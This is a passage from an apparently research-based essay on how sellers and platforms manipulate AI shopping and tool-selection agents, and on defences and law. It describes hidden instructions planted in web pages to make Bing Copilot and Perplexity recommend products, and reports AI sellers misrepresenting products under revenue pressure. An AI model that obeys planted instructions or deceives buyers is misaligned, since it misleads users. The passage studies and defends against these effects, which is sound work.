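The Gemini sellers could also write accurate descriptions when told to. In a shorter run on Amazon, telling them to claim only what their tool returns raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%. Telling them instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered it to 30%. But vendors write these instructions, and a vendor who asks for accurate descriptions may lose customers to one who doesn't.

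Training a model to sell can also make it less honest, though the evidence for a large effect is weak. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. With one training method, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57%. Nearly all the pitches were still accurate, and the training barely improved Qwen's sales.

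Harm can also arise when only a few sellers adapt. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) replayed real search requests in a simulated market of 100 websites. A search agent chose which sites to consult from short profiles the sites wrote about themselves. When a tenth of the sites could rewrite their profiles, those sites gained 48.6% more exposure in the answers, while the quality of the agent's site selection fell from 51.9 to 50.7 on a 100-point scale. Two repeat runs gave losses of 0.4 and 1.2 points, so the harm was small. But it didn't correct itself, because the profiles had almost stopped changing by the last 20 days of the 60-day run.

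### Cheap talk and lemons

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. But a seller wants the sale whether or not the product suits the buyer, so buyers learn little from a claim any seller could make.

Suppose half of the tools in a store are good and worth $10 a month to a user, and the other half are bad and worth $2. A good tool costs its provider $7 a month to run, and a bad one costs $1. If only providers of good tools write "works on every product page", users can rely on the sentence and will pay up to $10 a month for those tools.

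But the sentence costs nothing to write, so the bad providers write it too. A tool with the sentence is now worth $6 on average, and users won't pay more than that. The good providers can't cover their costs, so they leave, and the price falls to $2 or less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 as a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

The market in this example can survive some lying. If a fraction x of the bad providers write the sentence, a tool that carries it is worth an average of

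(10 + 2x) / (1 + x)

dollars. This stays above $7 as long as x is below 0.6. Tang and colleagues' results have a similar pattern, with little harm to buyers from modest exaggeration and a collapse when it became general. The parallel is incomplete, because their tools all cost the same and none could leave the market.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 AI sellers and 12 AI buyers. One dishonest operator secretly controlled some of the sellers. Buyers made about ten bids per round when the operator controlled three sellers and six when it controlled nine. Some of this drop may reflect the smaller number of honest sellers.

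Nine of the twelve sellers were dishonest, but they took only 10% to 17% of the revenue. Ratings from earlier purchases probably helped buyers avoid them, even though the operator could replace a badly rated seller with a new one.

### Claims that someone can check

Verifiable claims can give buyers the information they lose when sellers can say anything without proof. Suppose four tools can answer 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of a user's questions, and the store offers to test any tool and publish the result. If no provider accepts, buyers expect each tool to answer 45% of the questions, the average for the four.

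The provider of the 90% tool gains by accepting. Buyers then expect an average of 30% from the other three, so the provider of the 60% tool accepts too. That lowers the expected average for the remaining two to 15%, and the provider of the 30% tool also accepts. Only the useless tool has no published result, so buyers can infer how bad it is.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. It holds only if sellers can't fake results and buyers treat a missing result as a bad sign. It is uncertain whether AI agents would treat a missing result that way.

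In *Advertising to Agents*, adding a checkable specification to a tool's description helped the tool about as much as adding one superlative. An honest provider therefore gains little from being precise unless the platform checks the claims or publishes its own records of what each tool returns.

Buyers may rely less on a signal once it becomes easy to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on the freelance hiring site Freelancer.com. Before the tool, a tailored letter was evidence that the applicant had made an effort. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories, which are harder to fake.

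### The sellers' dilemma

Sellers might all be better off if none of them exaggerated, but each has a reason to exaggerate. *Advertising to Agents* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. In its tests, combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's odds of being chosen by GPT-5.4 nano about 23-fold.

Suppose two equally good tools compete for 100 requests, and praise costs a provider the equivalent of 10 requests. If only one provider uses praise, it wins 96 requests, or 86 after the cost. The table shows the net result for provider A, then provider B.

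| | B writes plainly | B adds praise |
|---|---|---|
| A writes plainly | 50, 50 | 4, 86 |
| A adds praise | 86, 4 | 40, 40 |

A and B each do better by adding praise, whatever the other does, so both add it and end up with 40 each instead of 50. The user loses nothing in this example because the tools are equally good.

Users can lose too when an AI system reacts badly to several attacks at once. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated this on two live services, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They created web pages for invented products and, in some of them, hid instructions for the model to recommend the product. One such attack made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable one.

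In one experiment, researchers had four products compete and varied how many of them used an attack. A product did better if it attacked too, however many rivals were already attacking. But when all four attacked, each was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

Nestaas and colleagues found a similar pattern when models chose between news plugins, an early form of tool. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral plugin that combined several news sources. One provider could change this with an attack, but when several providers attacked, the model went back to the neutral plugin or picked none.

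These are 2024 models, and a newer one may not follow such instructions. But sellers have the same incentive to use any cheap method that wins customers from rivals who don't use it.

Sellers who compete repeatedly might hold back for fear of retaliation. In the table above, a provider who breaks a truce by adding praise gains 36 requests in the first round, then loses 10 in every later round because the other provider adds praise too. If a request in the next round is worth a fraction δ of one now, a provider does at least as well by keeping the truce when δ is at least 36/46, or about 0.78.

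In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) analyses this kind of repeated game and finds that a partly effective defence can make attacks more likely. To see why, suppose two sellers share a market equally and an attack costs 5% of total sales. A lone successful attacker takes every sale, while two drive away four-fifths of the customers and split the rest.

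If attacks always succeed, a truce holds when δ is at least 0.50. If a defence halves the success rate, the truce is harder to keep, because δ must be at least 0.57. Weaker attacks are less tempting, but sellers also lose much less if they fight. If the defence cuts the success rate to 10%, attacks are no longer profitable, so sellers have no reason to make them.

Hu assumes that each seller can see when another attacks. Sellers often can't see hidden text or secret forum posts, so truces are probably even harder to keep in practice.

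### The platform decides what comes first

In Tang and colleagues' market, the list order was random, so no seller could count on benefiting from it. A real platform chooses the order and can sell the best places. If sellers' descriptions become too similar to compare, those places become more valuable.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and its sellers as they learn to profit from an agent's biases. The simulation uses no language models and assumes very strong position effects. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on payments rather than quality, and also controls badges and decoys (inferior products that make another look better). Six sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to optimize their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds.

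The simulated agent gives each product a score of

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and a higher score makes a product more likely to be chosen. The bias term includes 0.90 for a place in the top three and another 0.40 for first place, so first place adds 1.30. Affonso says that quality and price together vary the score by about 0.15, but the values listed for the six products give a range of only about 0.05.

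With those values, first place multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.7, while being the best product instead of the worst multiplies them by only 1.06. The model thus assumes that merit has almost no effect on the agent's choice. Affonso justifies this assumption by citing Claude Sonnet 4's strong preference for the top row in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, but an extra quarter of a star was enough to offset that preference.

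In the simulation, consumer surplus is the quality of the purchased product minus its price. When only the platform learned, surplus fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% fall expected from adding the two separate effects.

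The extra harm arises because the platform lets sellers of poor products buy the positions the agent is most likely to choose. The worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is vertical because the platform and the sellers have different roles in the same supply chain, and tacit because they never communicate.

The sellers' optimization hurt consumers only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment, and it still helped them when payment made up two-thirds of the ranking. Affonso concludes that the platform's choice works like a switch, but the test didn't include any payment shares between two-thirds and 100%, so the change could be gradual. The 37.1% is not a forecast for real shops, because the simulated agent gives merit so little weight. The results more plausibly show that the ranking policy helps determine whether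 sellers' optimization benefits or harms consumers.

The simulated platform also earns money only from sellers' payments, and its customers can't leave. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI search service whose users can go elsewhere. As the alternatives improve, the service can profitably show advertisements to fewer users and on fewer queries. Competition between platforms may therefore limit how far they favour paying sellers. This protection is weaker when an agent shops for the user, because a user who never sees the better watch has little reason to switch.

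## Defences in the agent, the platform and the law

A user rarely sees the options an agent rejected, so a defence has to work before the purchase. The company that runs the agent can change the agent's instructions, how it compares options, or the model itself. Platforms can check what sellers write, and regulators can penalize shops that mislead.

### Instructions

An extra sentence in the prompt is easy to add, but its effect is hard to predict. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, telling agents to ignore position had little effect. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusts expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect, but they decided the agents' choices when the prompt said that the user values them.

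Longer advice helps somewhat more. Li and colleagues gave agents in the CAVEAT marketplaces several paragraphs of advice, which was to keep to the user's stated priorities, treat missing facts as unknown, continue past the first acceptable product, and reread the listing before buying. With the shops' steering switched on, this raised GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of buying the best product from 11.7% to 30.0% in the general store, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 0% to 13.3% in the 88-page catalogue. The agents took about twice as many steps with the advice.

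Rewording a prompt can also replace one bias with another. When Blankenstein and colleagues rephrased GPT-3.5's standing instructions, the model was still biased but favoured different tools. A company that adjusts its prompt to remove one unfair preference should therefore check that it hasn't introduced another.

### Showing the options in more than one order

Suppose an agent compares two watches, A and B. B is better by 0.5 on the logit scale, and being listed first adds 1.0. When B is listed second, its net advantage is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the agent picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. When B is listed first, its advantage is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Without a position effect, the probability would be 62%.

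If the software shuffles the list once before each purchase, the agent picks B 60% of the time on average. This is close to 62%, but each user still has either a 38% or an 82% chance of getting B, depending on the order. Shuffling stops sellers from profiting from the first position, but it randomises the agent's error rather than removing it.

Averaging the scores from both orders removes the error. B's average advantage is (−0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, which equals its advantage in merit. Software that picks the watch with the higher average score will pick B every time.

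Many commercial models return only a choice, so the software has to count votes. One vote from each order isn't enough. In this example, both votes go to B 31% of the time and to A 11% of the time, and they split 58% of the time. If a coin toss settles the splits, B again wins 60% of the time. With ten votes from each order, B wins a majority about 77% of the time and ties about 12% of the time, but each purchase then takes twenty runs. A split vote is still a useful sign that the agent should look for more evidence or ask the user.

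With eight products, eight rotations of the list put each product in every position once. This cancels the effect of position exactly only if each position has the same effect whatever the products are, and earlier experiments suggest that it often doesn't. Reordering also discards any useful information in the shop's ranking, and it can't help a product that the agent never found.

Ranking a list in several random orders also gives little protection against persuasive wording. When Nimase and colleagues ranked every list in ten random orders and took the median, the best attack still moved 24% of its targets to first place.

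### A fixed objective and a check before buying

Li and colleagues built a more demanding defence from the failures they had observed. CAVEAT-Harness changes the software around the model and leaves the model alone. It works in four steps:

1. Before browsing, the model turns the request into a written specification. This lists the requirements, the preferences and only those priorities that the user stated, and it stays the same for the whole run.
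2. The agent searches the shop as usual. It counts a product with a missing or contradictory fact as unresolved, and excludes a product only if it fails a requirement or another product beats it outright.
3. Before buying, the agent can call a checking tool. It submits every product that could still be the best, and shows that it has covered the results by quoting the shop's total or going through every numbered page. Unknown facts that matter to the request block the decision.
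4. Once the tool approves a product, the agent rereads the listing to make sure that it is buying the right one.

The harness uses only the request and what the agent can see in the shop. The table shows how often, in percent, agents bought the best product when all the steering mechanisms were on.

| Shop and model | Ordinary agent | Written advice | CAVEAT-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store, GPT-5.6-Terra | 11.7 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
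| 88-page catalogue, GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 13.3 | 80.0 |
| Short-term lodging, GPT-5.6-Terra | 16.7 | not tested | 50.0 |
| General store without laptops, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | not tested | 4.2 |

The written advice contained the same principles as the harness. Agents given the advice took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent, and those using the harness took 2.6 times as long, so extra effort explains little of the gain.

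In the large catalogue, the specification alone reached 6.7% and the checking tool alone 66.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the agent show that it had searched enough. Agents with the tool also tended to search more widely before calling it, which accounted for some of the benefit. These figures come from only three runs of each of five tasks, so the difference between 66.7% and 80.0% is two purchases.

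The smaller Qwen model gained almost nothing, apparently because it couldn't carry out the procedure reliably. Li and colleagues therefore trained it further in two stages. First it learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's successful runs with the harness in a separate practice shop. Then it shopped for laptops in CAVEAT and learned from the action GPT-5.6-Sol would have taken on each page Qwen reached, including those it reached by mistake.

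With the harness, the resulting model, CAVEAT-27B, bought the best product in 11 of 48 runs (22.9%) on product types it hadn't seen in the second stage, compared with 2 for the untrained model. In the lodging marketplace, it succeeded in 2 of 12 runs, and the untrained model in none. Training can teach some of the procedure, but CAVEAT-27B still performed far worse than the larger models.

The harness suits requests with a definite answer. A request for "a good watch" gives it little to put in the specification. If one laptop is lighter and another lasts longer, both pass the check, and the agent has to ask the user or guess. The check also relies on the shop's own count of its results, so a shop could defeat it by understating the total. Li and colleagues leave the study of shops that adapt to agents for later work.

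### A random choice among capable tools

An agent usually decides in a single step which tools can do a job and which one to use. Blankenstein and colleagues separate the two decisions. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and returns only the tools that can handle it. Ordinary code then picks one of these at random.

In a test of 1,000 requests, each with eight tools of which two to five were suitable, 99.6% of the tools that the filter let through were suitable. It found 88.6% of all the suitable tools, but only 77% when there were just two. The filter therefore errs mostly by leaving out suitable tools. This is better than letting unsuitable ones through because, although it is unfair to the provider, it is usually harmless to the user.

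For GPT-4.1 mini, the remedy cut tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108, position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, and the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. One weather tool still received too few calls, perhaps because the model had trouble using it even when no other tool was available.

Filtering for capable tools and then picking one at random is fair to providers, but the user loses out when some of those tools work better than others. The filter also relies on the providers' descriptions. When the Gemini sellers in Tang and colleagues' experiment all claimed the same abilities, the filter would have let most of the useless tools through. If all ten tools had passed, random picks would have answered 28% of the Amazon questions, about as many as the misled buyers answered without the filter.

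### Comparing facts in a plain table

An agent could also separate reading from choosing. One model call would read each listing separately and fill in fixed fields such as price, rating and battery life. A second call would compare these fields without seeing badges, photographs or sales language. If the user's criteria are precise, ordinary code can do the comparison, so a listing's position does not affect the choice.

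The closest available evidence suggests that a plain format isn't enough. Allouah and colleagues gave agents structured product data with no images, and the agents still favoured products in certain positions and products with the "Overall Pick" badge. A neutral table therefore has to leave out the shop's endorsements, and if a model makes the final choice, the software also has to vary the order of the rows.

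Removing too much information can backfire. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced tool descriptions with random text, Gemini's choices became more uneven. If products look alike in a table, a model may similarly fall back on position or a familiar brand.

Someone also has to choose the table's fields. Without a column for the returns policy, the agent can miss a good reason to avoid a watch. If the table records the advertised price when the version the user needs costs more, it repeats the mistake that drip pricing encourages. Filling in the table takes an extra model call for each product and doesn't correct a false claim about battery life.

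### Detecting text written to win

A platform can screen descriptions for manipulation before an agent reads them. Nimase and colleagues tried three kinds of filter. The first searches for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice". The second measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so it catches gibberish but misses fluent advertising. The third uses a language model to judge whether a description is written to influence a ranking or to inform a buyer.

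The table shows how much of each method's rank gain remains if the platform replaces every flagged description with the original. A gain of 1 means moving from last place to first.

| Method | No filter | Model judge | Keyword filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search with feedback, text by Llama | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Repeated search with feedback, text by Qwen | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
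| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite with added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The two filters catch different methods, so together they work much better than either alone. But the most effective attack, using text written by Qwen, still keeps nearly half of its gain.

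Each filter also wrongly flags 6% of untouched descriptions, and the two together flag 10%. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 listings contain text that Qwen wrote by repeated search. The judge would flag 11 of these (22%) and 57 of the other 950 (6%), so about five in six of the flagged listings would come from sellers who had not manipulated them.

The error rate can be much higher in an unfamiliar catalogue. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of untouched descriptions in four collections, it flagged 43% of untouched descriptions in a fifth. The attackers also did not try to evade the judge, but a real seller could rewrite a description until it passed.

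These filters assess a description's purpose and style but not its accuracy. The judge flagged about three-quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics. If those additions were accurate, removing them would deprive the buyer of useful information.

### Public records of performance

Tang and colleagues propose that a platform publish what each tool returned when it ran, next to the provider's description. Buyers could then check claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust. The team didn't test the proposal on buyers, but their experiment shows that such records are practical for data tools, because fixed rules could grade the results without a language model.

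Software can also compare descriptions with these records. When two models from different companies judged which facts the descriptions claimed, they agreed on 97% of decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

Such comparisons could have given early warning of the collapse in the Gemini sellers' markets. Within three rewrites, the number of claims contradicted by the sellers' own records had passed the peak in any other market. This happened in or before the round when buyers' success first fell.

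Records have to stay current. A provider that recognized a test could return better results than customers get, and a platform that earns money from placement may have little incentive to publish evidence against its advertisers. For consumer goods, the equivalent records would be return rates or laboratory test results, which take longer to collect and are a weaker guide to whether a product suits a particular user.

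Tang and colleagues also suggest testing how models behave as sellers before companies use them to sell. A tester would give the model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, then count the model's claims that contradict the information. The instructions would have to leave out whether the model should be honest, as a real vendor's might.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

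The evidence is mixed on whether salience sways agents because they reason poorly, in which case better models should make the other defences unnecessary. In CAVEAT's general store, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut its purchases of promoted products from 38.3% to 8.3%. However, Sun and colleagues found no reliable gain from reasoning or from larger models.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Each CAVEAT request has one right answer, so a model that checks more facts can discover that the promoted laptop is worse. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose between a cheaper product and a better one. Neither choice is wrong, so there is no mistake for longer reasoning to correct. Their cues also came from the shopper, so a model that reasons longer may give them more weight.

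*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a mock grocery store, where they chose between products in six categories. In some runs the shop had preselected a product, and in others it indicated that other shoppers preferred one. If a nudge had no effect, the models would follow it half of the time.

Agents took the preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. For the product that other shoppers preferred, the rate rose from 96% to 98%. The paper concludes that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility and doesn't make it more robust, but this gives a lot of weight to a two-point rise. The effect of preselection fell by more, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it disappeared, with the rate dropping from 84% to 48%.

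More reasoning seems to help a model ignore a preselected box, which contains almost no information about a product, but not other shoppers' preferences, which contain some. The larger model from each company also followed those preferences more strongly than the smaller one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them every time, with or without reasoning.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports a similar split in reviewing academic papers, a task with right answers. Changing the position of the options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 1. Cues that looked relevant, such as a famous affiliation, lowered the accuracy of every model tested.

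As agents become more capable, position effects will therefore probably shrink before cues that resemble evidence lose their influence. Greater capability may not help enough with search, since GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort never got past the first page of the large catalogue when the shop was steering it. An agent also can't detect a plausible lie by reasoning about a page if nothing else on the page contradicts it.

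### What the law requires

The law deals most directly with deception. In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule bans fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones, and older FTC guidance covers invented former prices. Li and colleagues reviewed the rules on online selling when they designed CAVEAT, and they left such practices out because they are deceptive.

EU platform regulation requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, and the European Commission's guidelines also cover payments that affect rank. The FTC has guidance on advertisements that resemble independent content. Its 2025 rule on unfair or deceptive fees targets drip pricing, but only for live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

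The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. A 2022 FTC staff report on deceptive design describes preselected options, pressure to buy quickly and obstacles to changing one's mind.

Disclosure alone doesn't protect an agent. CAVEAT's shops labelled their sponsored products, but sponsored placement was still the most damaging of the eight mechanisms. A label could be more useful to the software around the model, which could use it to remove paid listings or return them to their normal place before the model reads the page.

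Most of these rules also assume that a person is looking at the page. If a shop alters a photograph of a watch so that only an AI agent mistakes it for a Rolex, a regulator has to decide whether misleading the agent counts as misleading its user.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), for businesses that use agents with their customers, for example to recommend products. The CMA holds the business responsible if its agent does something illegal. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), consumer law and the CMA's new enforcement powers apply to an agent's conduct just as they do to a person's. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), notes that fines can reach 10% of a company's annual global turnover.

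The guidance applies most clearly to a shop's own assistant. It is less clear how far the same rules protect a customer's agent from the way a shop arranges its page.

The law can also apply to agents in principle without being enforced. The law firm Linklaters describes the CMA's work on agents so far as research and guidance. The EU and US documents that Li and colleagues cite are rules, guidance and reports on online selling, and none is an enforcement case about an AI agent.
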